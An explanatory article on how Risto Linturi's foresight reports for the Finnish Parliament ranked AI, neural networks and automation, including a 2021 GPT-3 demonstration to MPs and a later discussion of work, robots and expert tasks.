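# Artificial intelligence and automation in Risto Linturi's technology foresight reports for the Finnish Parliament

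## The reports and how they score a technology

The Radical Technology Inquirer (RTI) is a technology foresight method that the Finnish Parliament's Committee for the Future has developed since 2012. It ranks 100 emerging technologies by how much each could change society over about 20 years. The futurist Risto Linturi has written or co-written the main reports that use it. These reports rank artificial intelligence among the other technologies, and since 2024 they have also used it to make the assessments.

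Linturi has led several projects that pioneered new technologies, has directed the Radical Innovations Programme at Aalto University, and now does foresight research for companies and for Parliament, according to the biographical note in Linturi, Höyssä and colleagues (2022), *Radical Technology Inquirer*, the paper that sets out the method in full. The Committee for the Future, founded in 1993, is a standing committee of 17 members of parliament. The Parliament of Finland, on its page *Committee for the Future*, calls it a think tank for futures, science and technology policy. At least once a term the government submits a report on the country's long-term prospects, and the committee prepares Parliament's response. It also assesses new technologies and their effects on society, according to EPTA, the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network. In 2012 the committee commissioned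 the method from Linturi and Osmo Kuusi, a futures researcher who had worked for it since 1999, because it wanted a sound picture of how emerging technologies could affect society as a whole. Forecasts for a single industry could not provide this, because the technology that upends an industry often comes from outside it. The lithium battery, for example, matured in mobile phones before carmakers took it seriously. The method looks 20 years ahead to leave time for new laws and public investment.

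### The series

EPTA's page *Radical Technology Inquirer* lists the reports, which appeared in this order:

- Linturi, Kuusi and Ahlqvist (2013), in *Suomen sata uutta mahdollisuutta* ("A hundred new opportunities for Finland"), published the first list of 100 technologies.
- Kuusi and Anna-Leena Vasamo, a doctoral student, translated, updated and edited that book for foreign readers as Linturi, Kuusi and Ahlqvist (2015), *100 opportunities for Finland and the world*.
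- Linturi (2016), in *Technological change 2013–2016*, checked how far the hundred technologies had come.
- Linturi and Kuusi (2018), in *Societal transformation 2018–2037*, redesigned the scoring and drew up a new list of 100.
- A 2020 report on genetic engineering updated the entries on gene technology.
- *Pandemiateknologiat* ("Pandemic technologies", 2020), in Finnish only, applied the method's framework to COVID-19.
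- Linturi (2021), in *Towards a better future*, compared the expected changes with the United Nations' sustainable development goals.
- Björkroth, Jussila and colleagues (2025), in *Humanoid robots from now to 2040's*, tried out generative AI on one technology. Linturi is the fourth of five authors.
- Björkroth, Linturi and colleagues (2026), in *Societal transformations 2026*, assessed a new list of 100 technologies and used generative AI in most of the steps. Linturi is the second of five authors.

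The wording in the English edition of the first report is not always Linturi's. Some headings changed meaning in English. An entry whose Finnish title means "medicines based on genetic information" became "Drugs based on genetically modified organisms", and "reorganisation of learning" became "Schools in the cloud". Kuusi and Vasamo also updated the descriptions of the technologies and cut most of the conclusions about Finland.

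The idea for the method came from Ville Vähämäki, a member of parliament for the Finns Party who chaired the committee's section on radical technologies. In the preface to the 2013 report, Vähämäki complained that there were many lists of important technologies, but hardly anyone could explain why one entry ranked above another. Most lists also mixed ideas fresh from the laboratory with products about to go on sale, which made comparison impossible. Vähämäki wanted a tool that would rank technologies by stated criteria and that the committee could use again as things changed. Vähämäki and Maria Höyssä, the committee's senior adviser, also helped write the 2022 paper, so the fullest account of the method comes from people who designed, commissioned or used it.

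### From news links to a hundred entries

The 2018 version starts from technology news. In March 2013 the project had opened a Facebook group, which Linturi moderated with Olli Hietanen, the committee's permanent expert. Every discussion had to begin with a link to news of a breakthrough or of a clear advance in an older technology. By the 2018 round, the group had up to 2,600 members, who started 40 to 60 discussions a month. From this material the authors selected 1,600 links, suggested by 213 people, of whom nearly all were Finns and 26 were women. The links led to about 400 sources, almost all in English, and often to popular science and technology news instead of the original papers. Linturi had noticed in 2016 that some services grow user by user and make the news only once they are already important.

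The authors then sorted the links into ten broad groups and divided the groups into 100 entries, a number they chose because it is easy to communicate. They call each entry an anticipated radical technology, meaning a cluster of technical solutions that promise to remove the same bottleneck. Solar panels and fuel cells both produce electricity, but they are separate entries because different problems hold them back. A driverless car is an entry, and so are several of its components, because those components have other uses too. To qualify, an entry needed a function that could be mature and influential by 2037, and either a recent research breakthrough or clear signs that new products were spreading. The authors put whatever did not fit elsewhere into a residual category, number 101.

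Each entry received a maturity value from 1 to 7:

1. A reliable research team has shown in a theoretical model that the principle can work.
2. Laboratory tests have confirmed the model.
3. A laboratory prototype has the necessary function, but cost or durability remains a problem.
4. A working prototype meets the requirements for a commercial product and beats earlier solutions on benefits or on cost.
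5. Several well-funded companies are competing to build a production prototype, or one such prototype is nearly finished and its maker has invested in production.
6. Customers are receiving products in growing numbers, and prices should fall considerably.
7. Competing products are on sale and demand is rising.

The grades take account of funding as well as engineering. From grade 2 upwards, a technology needs funded research groups or investors. The authors looked at existing scales, including NASA's technology readiness scale, and found that NASA's gave too little weight to funding and market interest.

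### Twenty needs, each with a rival way of meeting it

The other half of the method describes society as 20 value-producing networks, areas of social life each defined by the need it serves, such as passenger transport, energy supply, health care, acquiring information and existential meaning. Linturi started from an intuitive list and compared it with industrial classifications and "Yellow Pages"-type directories, asking which need each kind of organisation mainly served. A church, for example, went under meaning in life. The list was complete when every kind of organisation had a place in it.

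Linturi and colleagues describe two regimes for every network, a concept they took from research on how societies switch from one technical system to another. The dominant regime is the established way of meeting a need, and the challenger regime is a rival way that new technologies could make possible. In energy supply, the dominant regime is centralised and based on fossil fuels, while the challenger is renewable and decentralised, with storage. In sustenance, the dominant regime consists of farms, the food industry and shops, and the challenger is urban growing and robotic cooking close to where people eat. They expect both regimes to exist side by side in 2037.

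Choosing a challenger involved judgment. For sustenance, the experts saw more than one credible future, including fully robotic farming in the countryside. The authors chose local production because it differs more clearly from current practice. This choice affects the results because a technology can receive the two highest impact scores only if it helps the chosen challenger.

### The 2,000 impact scores

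With 100 technologies and 20 networks there are 2,000 pairs. For the pairs where they saw a connection, the authors wrote a short statement of what the mature technology could do in that network. Linturi and Kuusi then gave every pair an impact score of 0, 1, 3, 5, 10 or 20. The thresholds are averages per person in the developed world:

| Impact score | What the mature technology would do in the network | Money per person per year | Or time |
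|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bring benefits that make it worth using | no threshold | no threshold |
| 3 | Have a tangible effect | €2–20 | 1–10 hours per person per year |
| 5 | Have a significant effect | €20–200 | 10–100 hours per person per year |
| 10 | Make the challenger regime possible, as one option among several | more than €200 | weekly effect on the daily life of at least one person in ten |
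| 20 | Form a necessary, irreplaceable part of the challenger regime | more than €200 | weekly effect on the daily life of at least one person in ten |

A technology's effect can be on money or time, and the larger effect decides the score. Between 10 and 20 points, the size of the effect doesn't matter; the technology has to be indispensable.

In logistics, 70 of the 100 technologies scored at least one point. Three-dimensional scanning of the surroundings got 20 because driverless transport requires it. Cheap solar power got 5 for its use in electric transport, and nanomaterials got 3 for making aircraft lighter. Ray guns got 1 because they can disrupt traffic. The score thus measures how much change a technology could cause, whether or not the change is welcome. It also leaves out indirect effects. Virtual reality glasses might reduce demand for physical goods, and so for freight, but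 they get no logistics points for this because they do not move any goods.

Experts reviewed the scores before they became final. Finnish innovation organisations invited 88 people to 12 workshops, two on the overall structure and ten on the individual networks. Linturi and Kuusi then decided the final scores themselves. They argue that this keeps the scoring consistent, because 5 points should mean the same in health care as in freight, and no panel of specialists knows every field well enough to ensure that.

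### Breadth, depth and maturity

The ranking follows from a short formula:

anticipated total value = maturity value × (sum of the 20 impact scores)

The highest possible total is 7 × 400 = 2,800. The top entry in 2018, on neural networks, scored 955.

Two entries show how the formula works. "Cloud computing and storage services" got 10 points in the exchange network and 1 to 5 points in each of 13 others, for a sum of 57. It had the top maturity value, 7, so its total was 57 × 7 = 399. "Curing and preventing dementia" got 20 points in health care, 10 in existential meaning, and 1 to 3 in each of seven other networks, for a sum of 44. Its maturity value was 3, so its total was 44 × 3 = 132.

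A technology that is mildly useful almost everywhere outscores one that would transform a single area of life. Much of this effect comes from the scale, because points rise far more slowly than the sums of money they represent. A technology worth €25 a year per person in each of two networks gets 5 + 5 = 10 points, the same as one worth €250 that makes a challenger regime possible in one network. But most of the threefold gap between cloud computing and dementia comes from maturity. If the dementia entry had been at grade 7, like cloud computing, its total would have been 308.

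Linturi and colleagues deliberately favour breadth. They designed the scoring with the internet of 1993 in mind. Nobody could then have called it essential to transport, health care or any other single network, but it would probably have earned 1 to 5 points in most of them, for a high total. They also argue that a technology with many possible markets attracts steadier investment. Because the ranking rewards breadth, it is a poor guide to what matters most within one field, and a reader who wants to know that has to look at the scores for that network.

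### The star ratings of 2013

The first report used stars instead of published totals as its main grade. The 25 highest-ranked technologies got four stars, the next 25 three, the next 25 two and the last 25 one. Four stars therefore don't show how far ahead of the rest a technology was. Cloud computing and drugs that prevent dementia had four stars in 2013. Quantum computers and vactrains (trains in airless tubes) had one.

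Linturi and colleagues based the stars on 25 indicators, which they set out in the English edition. Twenty were impact scores, one for each value-producing network, much as in 2018. The other five were the technology's expected maturity in 2020–2030 (1 to 4 points), its scientific promise (0 to 2), research and development for the world market (0 or 1), Finnish competence in the field (0 or 1), and Finnish access to the relevant markets (0 to 3). In slightly simplified terms, they multiplied the sum of the 20 impact scores by the sum of the other five indicators.

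Finnish interests could therefore supply up to 4 of the 11 points in the multiplier. A technology could rank higher because Finnish companies were well placed to sell it, which has no bearing on how much it might change the world. The 2018 report dropped the export criteria and multiplied by maturity alone. It also graded a technology's current stage of development instead of forecasting its maturity.

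The 2013 impact scores were also rougher. The three authors and Hietanen made what the English edition calls "ad hoc judgments", without the later thresholds in euros and hours. Several of the networks already had the expected change in their names, such as "Automation of passenger vehicle traffic", which the 2018 list calls "Passenger transport". A change in an entry's standing between the two reports can therefore reflect the new method as much as progress in the technology.

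### What a high score means

A high score in either version marks a large possible impact, not a prediction that something will happen by a given date. Each impact score estimates how much a technology could change the way people meet a given need if it matures. The maturity value roughly indicates how likely the bottleneck is to be overcome within the period, but it gives no probability or year. Linturi and colleagues call the order of the technologies only indicative because the scoring is coarse.

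Vähämäki claimed more for the model in the foreword to the 2016 follow-up, writing that it could predict how fast, and how probably, clusters of technologies will advance. The reports' prose also sometimes makes stronger claims than their numbers do. The summary of the 2018 report in the Global Trends and Future Scenarios Index's *Societal Transformations 2018 to 2037* includes the expectation that, by 2037, several of the technologies will each have affected organisations and everyday life more than the internet and smartphones have.

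## Machine learning and AI assistants, compared with large language models

Machine learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which programs adjust themselves to examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its most successful form is the neural network, a web of simple computing units loosely modelled on nerve cells. A large language model is a neural network that has learned from very large amounts of text and can write, answer questions, program and act through other software. The first Finnish report, in 2013, treated the parts of this field as separate technologies. In 2018, neural networks topped the list of 100 technologies. In 2021, Linturi arranged for members of parliament to question a language model.

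### From scattered entries to a chapter, 2013–2016

None of the 100 entries of 2013 has artificial intelligence or machine learning in its title. In the English edition, Linturi and colleagues spread the subject over two groups of entries:

| Entry in 2013 | Group | Stars |
|---|---|---|
| Open data and big data | Social innovations | 4 |
| Automatic speech recognition and translation | Social innovations | 3 |
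| Emotion management in robots and automatic recognition of emotions | Social innovations | 3 |
| Pattern recognition and pattern search services | Algorithms and systemic solutions | 3 |
| Simulation and mapping of brain | Algorithms and systemic solutions | 3 |
| Predictive analytics based on self-organizing data | Algorithms and systemic solutions | 2 |

Speech recognition thus appeared alongside crowdfunding and gamification, and pattern recognition alongside cloud computing. Each title describes a single function, such as recognising speech or a mood, as a separate problem. Neural networks have since become the usual way to perform most of these functions.

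The stars show which technologies the authors expected most from. Big data was among the top 25, but predictive analytics based on self-organising data ranked somewhere between 51st and 75th. That entry was the nearest thing to artificial intelligence in the 2013 list, and the technology existed only as prototypes, according to the committee's foreword to *Tekoälyratkaisut tänään ja tulevaisuudessa* ("AI solutions today and in the future"), a later book by Ailisto, Myllymäki and colleagues (2022). In the same book Linturi calls self-organisation, guided in various ways, the core of what people now mean by AI, so the 2013 ranking placed the field's central idea well below the data it relies on.

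The international futures community also became aware of the possibilities and threats of deep learning only around the beginning of 2015, as Kuusi and Heinonen (2020) recall in *Tulevaisuuspolkuja kapeasta tekoälystä vahvaan tekoälyyn* ("Future paths from narrow to strong AI").

In the 2016 follow-up, Linturi grouped the technology news of the previous three years by theme, and "Artificial intelligence (AI) and algorithmic reasoning" became a chapter. At six pages, it was one of the shorter ones. Energy technology had fourteen pages, as did measuring instruments and telecommunications.

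The big data entry disappeared in the next round. Linturi and colleagues explain in their 2022 paper on the method that they split it into several entries defined by function, because the greatest unrealised potential had moved from forming data to processing it.

### First place in 2018

The top entry of 2018 was "Neural networks and deep learning". In deep learning, a network has many layers and learns in stages. In the AI book, Linturi gives the example of reading, where the network first learns to recognise the shapes of lines, then letters, words, sentences and finally meanings. Researchers knew the idea in the 1990s, but computers have only recently become fast enough to apply it widely.

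Linturi and Kuusi gave the entry points in all 20 value-producing networks. It got 20 points in four of them, 10 in seven, 5 in seven and 3 in two:

(4 × 20) + (7 × 10) + (7 × 5) + (2 × 3) = 191

Its maturity value was 5, so the total was 191 × 5 = 955, far ahead of the rest, as the scores that Linturi and colleagues published show:

| Rank | Entry in 2018 | Sum of impact scores | Maturity value | Total |
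|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neural networks and deep learning | 191 | 5 | 955 |
| 2 | Autonomous cars and trucks | 134 | 5 | 670 |
| 3 | Environment scanning and positioning | 93 | 7 | 651 |
| 4 | AI performing local work on global basis | 159 | 4 | 636 |
| 5 | DNA reading and writing | 90 | 7 | 630 |
| 6 | Rapid development of photovoltaics | 84 | 7 | 588 |
| 7 | Commercial platforms for sharing economy | 97 | 6 | 582 |
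| 8 | Speech recognition, synthesis and interpreting | 93 | 6 | 558 |

Neural networks would have stayed first even with a maturity grade of 4, which would have given them a total of 764. At grade 3, the stage of a laboratory prototype, their total would have fallen to 573 and they would have dropped to seventh place. The impact scores leave a similar margin. The four scores of 20 were for automation of work, work and income, acquiring information, and power structures. If Linturi and Kuusi had given 10 in each of these, the total would still have been 755.

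Speech recognition got a maturity value of 6 and neural networks a 5, which looks odd because speech recognition already ran largely on neural networks in 2018. Each technology got a single grade for all its uses, and the report lists this among the weaknesses of its method, since a technology can be ready for one use long before another.

The fourth-ranked entry, "AI performing local work on global basis", comes closest to the AI services that companies now sell over the internet. The committee's foreword describes it as AI services that replace human work regardless of location. Linturi and Kuusi gave it 20 points each for remote impact, power structures, and "proficiency and its proof", their term for learning and showing what one has learned.

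Speech recognition and interpreting, in eighth place, got 10 points in four networks (exchange, work and income, redressing disabilities, and collaboration and trust) but only 5 for acquiring information. The example for logistics was a delivery robot that talks to customers and acts as a shop, so speech was mainly a way to operate a machine or make a deal. Even a score of 5 stood for up to 100 hours a year per person, or about 16 minutes a day. But neural networks, a separate entry, got 20 points for acquiring information. People now reach much of what a neural network has learned by talking to it, and neither entry covered that combination.

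### From certified research to AI and crowdsourcing

In the network "acquiring information", Linturi and colleagues say people need information they perceive as trustworthy and credible about people and things that interest them. The dominant regime is certified research, reports and news, and the challenger is a combination of AI, crowdsourcing, and personal instruments and applications. AI appears in the short descriptions of five of the 20 challenger regimes: this one and those for automation of work, redressing disabilities, learning, and producing experiences.

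The report also estimates how much the combined value of all technologies in each network grew between the two rounds. For acquiring information, the figure works out at about 2.6 times, ninth of 20 and level with safety and security. Passenger transport led with about 4.7 times. The report treats the two rounds as comparable enough for this estimate, but the scoring was redesigned between them, so the ranking is more reliable than the multiples.

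The forecast about AI has held up well. Many people now ask a language model questions they would once have taken to a search engine, a newspaper or a reference book. Crowdsourcing also plays a part that the short description does not mention, since language models learn from text that crowds have written. According to Linturi's chapters in the book by Ailisto and colleagues, Wikipedia made up about three per cent of the training material of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which also included online discussions. The old regime also survives, partly as a source for the models.

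The definition describes a need for information that people *perceive* as trustworthy. The word "perceive" matters more now than it did in 2018, because a language model can meet that need with a fluent answer that is wrong. Linturi encountered this problem in 2021.

### GPT-3 before the committee, 2021

Experts had told the committee that AI might soon hold millions of conversations at once on social media, with people who would struggle to tell they were talking to a machine. The committee asked Linturi to demonstrate how well GPT-3 could converse. His statement on the experiment is dated 11 April 2021. The book that reprints it, with a newer introduction by Linturi, has a foreword dated 16 February 2022. Both came before OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but GPT-3 had been available since 2020. Linturi therefore saw the importance of language models early, but had not predicted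 them.

GPT-3 predicts which word is most likely to come next in a text. By repeating this step, it can continue any text in the same style and on the same theme. Linturi compares it to a playwright. In his example, the text says that the moon is made of cheese, so GPT-3 continues it as a fairy tale and may add flying cows.

A service called Project December used GPT-3 to hold conversations. The user first described a situation and a character. The service sent GPT-3 this description, the user's question and the start of a line for the character. GPT-3 completed the line, and the service showed the user only that line. For each later question, the service sent the whole dialogue again.

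Linturi and Maria Höyssä, the committee's adviser, created two characters. "Muskie" was a technology entrepreneur modelled on Elon Musk, and "Saara" was an environmental policy expert modelled on Greta Thunberg. Linturi and Höyssä practised with both characters, then asked them questions that members of parliament had sent in, and finally let the committee question them in a remote meeting.

Both characters ran on the same model, but their answers differed as their descriptions would suggest. When asked how to reduce mental health problems affordably, Muskie found no solution, while Saara proposed safety nets, a basic income and housing as a basic right. On Finland's low birth rate, Muskie suggested immigration, and Saara replied that the country had enough people.

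Some answers were plainly false. Saara said that energy renovation could create more than 500,000 jobs in Finland, "nearly half of the workforce", although the Finnish workforce is more than 2.5 million. Muskie claimed to have a team building a flying transport system, with a prototype due the next year.

Linturi concluded that users must check whatever such a system tells them, and that its value lies in widening their view of a problem. Linturi also concluded that the description of the character shapes the answers far more than any bias in the training material does. The experiment is weak evidence for that, because Linturi and Höyssä wrote the descriptions, chose and reworded the members' questions, and judged the results themselves. Each description also included an example answer. Linturi points out that the example for Muskie praised urban farming under LED lights, which Muskie then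 recommended in the practice conversation.

From the experiment Linturi drew a broader vision of "supporting intelligence" (*tukiäly*), AI that helps a person see meanings and possibilities through conversation. Anyone would be able to consult it, at work and at home. It would draw on all available text and images and on the user's surroundings, and it would teach new skills. Linturi saw two ways of getting there:

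- In "AI guided by big brother", developers and regulators decide what values the system has. This may make it safer, but people disagree about whose values to use, and the result may be too dim to discuss anything difficult.
- In "the little siblings' supporting intelligence", each user sets the character and values. The danger is that some users want to harm themselves or others.

Linturi wanted Finland to promote supporting intelligence as a civil right across the EU, because he expected people without it to fall behind those who had it. He proposed a customisable model at least as good as GPT-3 in every EU language, which would cost a fraction of public broadcasting budgets. He also objected to the European Commission's draft AI Act because he thought its ban on certain practices threatened aids for disabled people and users who give an AI a role to help them think. OpenAI had already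 stopped allowing open, uncensored services in which users could freely assign GPT-3 a role.

Linturi's most specific forecast depended on how much text GPT-3's successors would produce. At the time, GPT-3 applications were producing nearly 5 billion words a day, which Linturi equated with about 100 million newspaper articles a month. If the successors were producing 10 billion articles a day later in the decade, some 3,000 times as much, Linturi expected that the mass media would be dead, a large share of social media participants would be virtual, people would get their information mainly by talking to AI, and the courts would struggle with complaints that AI had written almost automatically.

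### What they named, implied and missed

By late 2026 a single leading model can translate, hold a spoken conversation, interpret pictures, write programs and use other software to carry out long tasks. Personal agents built on such models search the web, handle messages and buy things for their users.

The reports named several of these abilities early, listing speech recognition and translation in 2013. The 2018 report described AI services replacing human work regardless of location, and AI competing with research and news as a source of information. In 2021 Linturi described a general conversational adviser and expected it to understand images. Both of Linturi's paths now exist. The big commercial services let users choose a role and tone within limits set by the company, while anyone with suitable hardware can download an open model and instruct it more freely. Newspapers and social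 media still exist, though the decade has about three years left.

The idea of a general technology is only implicit in the 2018 scores. Neural networks scored points in every network, which no other entry in the top ten did, so Linturi and Kuusi clearly expected them to matter everywhere. But they scored neural networks as a technique that many products would use. If one system could do everything in the three entries on neural networks, AI services and speech, and were given the highest of the three scores in each network, it would total 226, only 35 more than neural networks alone. The scoring therefore had room for a general system, which would have ranked first.

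Neither the 2013 list nor the 2018 top ten includes the large language model, a single model trained mainly on text that handles tasks the lists split among many entries. Linturi and colleagues define each entry by the bottleneck it removes, which made such a model hard to see, because one advance that removes bottlenecks in translation, conversation and programming together has no obvious place. The timing also made it harder, since OpenAI published its first GPT model only in June 2018.

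Once GPT-3 existed, Linturi recognised its breadth, noting that it could discuss religion, economics, literature and almost anything else. But in the same statement Linturi said that AI applications were still suited only to narrow tasks and lacked common sense. Linturi also warned that GPT-3 was coherent but not faultless in reasoning or arithmetic, and the leading models have since become strong at both. Neither of Linturi's chapters mentions writing software, now one of the main uses of language models. Linturi envisaged supporting intelligence as an adviser and, apart from the near-automatic complaints, did not describe an agent that acts on the user's behalf with access to the user's accounts.

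### AI beyond human control

Loss of control over AI is at most a minor theme in the series up to 2022. None of the 2013 entries or the 2018 top ten is about machines that surpass people or escape their control. The 20 points that neural networks got for power structures measure the size of the effect, not who would gain power. In their 2022 paper, Linturi and colleagues call the breadth of the coming changes alarming, but they worry about whether institutions, carmakers and schools can keep up.

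The threats in Linturi's own chapters on AI all come from people. They include identity theft, spying, mass manipulation, and hostile use of robots and AI for military, economic or political ends. Linturi thought language models could already endanger societies if someone used them on a large scale in social media and customer service. His remedy would be either openness about an AI's goals or public control of content. He did not discuss a system that pursues goals of its own, and remarked that AI evidently lacks will and feelings.

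Other contributors to the book by Ailisto and colleagues mostly dismissed the question. Petri Ylikoski, a professor at the University of Helsinki, called rule by machines far more intelligent than people a fantasy, given current knowledge. Ylikoski saw a more immediate danger in carelessly designed systems that their users do not understand, leaving nobody in control. The committee adopted this warning in its foreword and added that control could instead pass to those with power over the algorithms.

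In the opening chapter, the AI researchers Heikki Ailisto and Petri Myllymäki wrote that a human-like AI capable of threatening people was very unlikely to arise by accident. They acknowledged that experts disagreed widely about when, if ever, truly intelligent systems might appear, but they expected every AI system to remain narrow far into the future. General-purpose language models proved them wrong within a few years.

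## Robots and the automation of expert and service work

Linturi and Kuusi judged neural networks indispensable to the future of both automation and employment. They also described what would replace today's regimes in work, health care and education. The table lists each current regime and its replacement as Linturi and colleagues published them. The last column comes from slides that Linturi (2018) prepared for Parliament, which rate each change's effect on income gaps and unemployment with up to three pluses and three minuses.

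| Network | Dominant regime | Challenger regime | Income gaps and unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation of work | Centralised automation and human-steered machines | Decentralised robotics based on AI and crowdsourcing | ++ / −−− |
| Work and income | Salaried jobs, with specialisation and exchange | Cooperation, self-sufficiency and micro-entrepreneurs | +++ / −− |
| Health care | The health care system and general recommendations | Self-diagnosis, gamification and individual nutrition | + / − |
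| Proficiency and its proof | Schools, their qualifications and on-the-job learning | Independent and flipped learning, AI and proof of skill | ++ / − |

Gamification adds points, levels and other game features to an activity such as exercise. In flipped learning, students study the material on their own and use lessons to practise. Automation of work is the only one of the four with more minuses than pluses.

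### From new machines to a new way of working

The Finnish slides word the first pair differently. The old regime combines machine power with human intelligence, and the new one combines machine intelligence with crowdsourcing. Robotics appears only in the English wording. Under the Finnish wording, a program that settles insurance claims would fit the new regime just as well as a robot that loads trucks.

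Automation would spread to more places because intelligent machines can handle varied work. A conventional factory robot repeats one movement, so it pays for itself only in a plant that makes the same item thousands of times. A machine that can interpret its surroundings could also do one-off jobs in a shop, on a building site or at home. Linturi and colleagues expected manufacturing to shift in the same way, from centralised, repetitive production to robots making single items close to the customer.

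Linturi argues that technology affects work and income partly by changing the costs of production, of making deals and of finding a partner, and the advantage of large scale. Salaried employment depends on specialisation, where people do one thing for pay and buy nearly everything else. If solar panels, 3D printers and indoor farms let a household or a neighbourhood produce more of what it needs, it has to buy less. One of the 2,000 short statements in the 2018 report is that printing food from cultivated cells would promote self-sufficiency, and it got 3 points. Online platforms also make it cheaper for one person to find customers, and the entry on commercial sharing platforms got 10 points in this network. In his 2021 report, Linturi added that augmented reality, which overlays instructions on what a person sees, could guide someone remotely through almost any task.

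The last step of this argument is the weakest. Cheaper tools such as 3D printers make it easier to leave a job, but they do not replace the income that a salary provides during illness and lean months.

Of the 25 highest-ranked entries of 2018, only body analysers cheap enough for consumers got 20 points in health care. Neural networks and AI services got 10 each. Linturi and Kuusi therefore saw measurement as the main bottleneck. In the 2021 version, people would collect their own health data in a "digital twin", a computer model of themselves, and AI would help them see how their habits were likely to affect them. Linturi and colleagues concede that current laws, organisations and professional skills do not suit this change, and they leave politicians to decide whether it is desirable. Language models have since made it possible for AI to help without new measuring instruments, because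 people can describe their symptoms in words.

In education, the bottleneck is access to good teaching. AI translation and digital materials would remove it, and learners would prove their skills by means other than a degree, such as handling a situation in a simulated world. Yet education was among the networks that had changed least between the 2013 and 2018 reports. Linturi and colleagues attribute this to entrenched power structures and a lack of powerful backers for the new technologies. Schools and universities also certify what people know, and AI has made that role harder to replace in one respect, because language models that can tutor students can also write their essays.

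### AI that works anywhere

In the Finnish slides, the 2018 entry "AI performing local work on global basis" is simply "global work done by AI". It ranked two places below autonomous cars and trucks. The scores of the two entries show what Linturi and Kuusi expected of each:

| Network | AI performing local work | Autonomous cars and trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger transport | 10 | 20 |
| Logistics | 10 | 20 |
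| Remote impact | 20 | 5 |
| Automation of work | 5 | 10 |
| Work and income | 5 | 5 |
| Health care | 10 | 0 |
| Proficiency and its proof | 20 | 0 |
| Safety and security | 5 | 20 |
| Power structures | 20 | 0 |
| The other 11 networks together | 54 | 54 |
| **Sum of impact scores** | **159** | **134** |
| **Maturity value** | **4** | **5** |
| **Total** | **636** | **670** |

AI services receive three scores of 20, two of them because the services are not tied to a place. One is for "remote impact", the need to affect things where one is not present. The other is for "power structures", where the challenger regime replaces regional power with decisions that do not depend on location.

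The 5 points for automation of work are harder to explain, since the entry covers AI that replaces human work. A score of 5 stands for up to €200 per person per year. For Finland's roughly 5.6 million people, that is up to €1.1 billion, or the cost of some 22,000 jobs at €50,000 each. A technology with a larger effect can't score 10 unless it also makes the challenger regime possible, and here the challenger is decentralised. An AI service that one company sells worldwide may have seemed too centralised to qualify. But chatbots, which companies also tend to run centrally, got 10 points in the same network, so this can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps Linturi and Kuusi had already credited most of the effect to neural networks.

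With 20 points for automation of work, the entry would have totalled 174 × 4 = 696 and ranked above autonomous cars.

Linturi's slides link to a 2016 news story about a "robot lawyer", a chatbot that contested traffic tickets and had won 64 per cent of its cases. The chatbot entry ranked 17th, with 415 points.

### Vehicles, walking robots and robot hands

Most people today drive their own car, which stands parked for most of the day. An autonomous car can go on to the next passenger, so people could buy rides instead of cars. Linturi and colleagues point out that such cars would need less parking but more charging, and that they could store electricity for the grid while parked. City planners would have to consider all this together, which helps explain why the entry on autonomous vehicles got 10 points for the built environment. The entry also got 10 for automation of work, twice as many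 as the AI services.

General-purpose robots did less well. In 2013, Linturi and colleagues listed self-driving cars, walking robots with hands and remote-controlled robot hands as separate entries. These technologies face very different problems. A car has to cope with traffic and a walking robot with stairs and door handles, while a remote-controlled hand can rely on a person's judgment. In 2018, Linturi named autonomous robots among ten technologies with wide effects, but the report divided them into smaller entries. The 25 highest-ranked entries include autonomous cars and drones, but no walking robot. As with language models, the method had no obvious place for one machine that does many kinds of work.

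### Professions and laws for the transition

The 2018 report also proposed 100 legislative objectives and 200 new professions, which Linturi and Kuusi list by network. According to Vähämäki's preface to Linturi and Kuusi, the project consulted trade unions, ministries and research institutes about them. In Linturi's draft for energy, the legal aims include letting neighbours sell each other electricity. The professions include local energy installer, off-grid inspector and recycler of energy scrap, and most involve looking after new equipment. We cannot tell from a job title how many people will hold the job or whether a former truck driver could do it.

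Linturi's 2021 report lists broader preconditions for the transformations as a whole, including AI and robots, such as standard interfaces between technologies, public investment in infrastructure and the repeal of rules that favour old structures. In some cases, people would also have to give up some privacy.

The committee said that such proposals address only what to do if Finland wants the change to come faster. In a passage it reprinted in the foreword to *Tulevaisuuden sosioteknisiä vastakkainasetteluja* ("Sociotechnical confrontations of the future"; Ahlqvist 2019), the committee wrote that it is just as important to ask whether to speed the change up or slow it down. It added that every such change has losers, including owners whose property loses value and workers whose occupations disappear.

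### Who would gain and who would lose

Linturi's 2021 report rated all 20 transformations by how widely they would support the United Nations' development goals. Learning came first with a score of 4.18. Automation of work came fifth with 3.18, and health care scored 2.06. Work and income shared 18th place with 1.35.

The committee's foreword to that report calls the change in work and income the most controversial. Self-sufficiency would help people in poor regions make a living, and poverty would fall overall. But people who provide for themselves depend less on jobs, the financial system and tax-funded safety nets, so they have less reason to care about common decisions or about nature beyond their own surroundings. Linturi also warned that capital, resources, opportunities and freedoms could accumulate in the hands of a few.

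People could come to need each other too little to keep a welfare state going, or a few people could own what everybody needs. These dangers are opposites, but both could happen at once if households grew their own food with machines rented from a handful of companies.

Toni Ahlqvist, a professor and futures researcher who co-wrote the first report in 2013, examined the same technologies through such conflicts. His method, dialectical futures research, is based on the idea that a trend provokes a countertrend and that the tension between them produces something new. He sorted these tensions into ten fields, including algorithmic control, alienation and the geography of technology. The committee condensed the fields into 24 questions that anyone can ask about a technology, including how it centralises and spreads control over information, which resources gain or lose value, and whether it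 performs tasks that taxes usually pay for.

The committee applied the questions to voice assistants, the talking programs in phones and speakers, and found that several of the answers were mixed. An assistant gives its user information but also collects information about the user for a company. It can strengthen or weaken people's control over their own lives. The results for drones were similarly mixed. Drones can carry medicine to remote areas, but because they are cheap and fairly easy to fly, almost anyone can also use them to do harm.

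This reading shows a weakness in the pairs of regimes, because "decentralised" can describe where a machine works, who uses it or who controls it. One machine can be decentralised in the first two senses and centralised in the third. The 24 questions show this ambiguity but do not indicate which tendency will prevail.

### Expert work has moved faster than robots

In the 2018 maturity values, autonomous vehicles were one grade ahead of AI services. AI services have since overtaken them, most clearly in programming.

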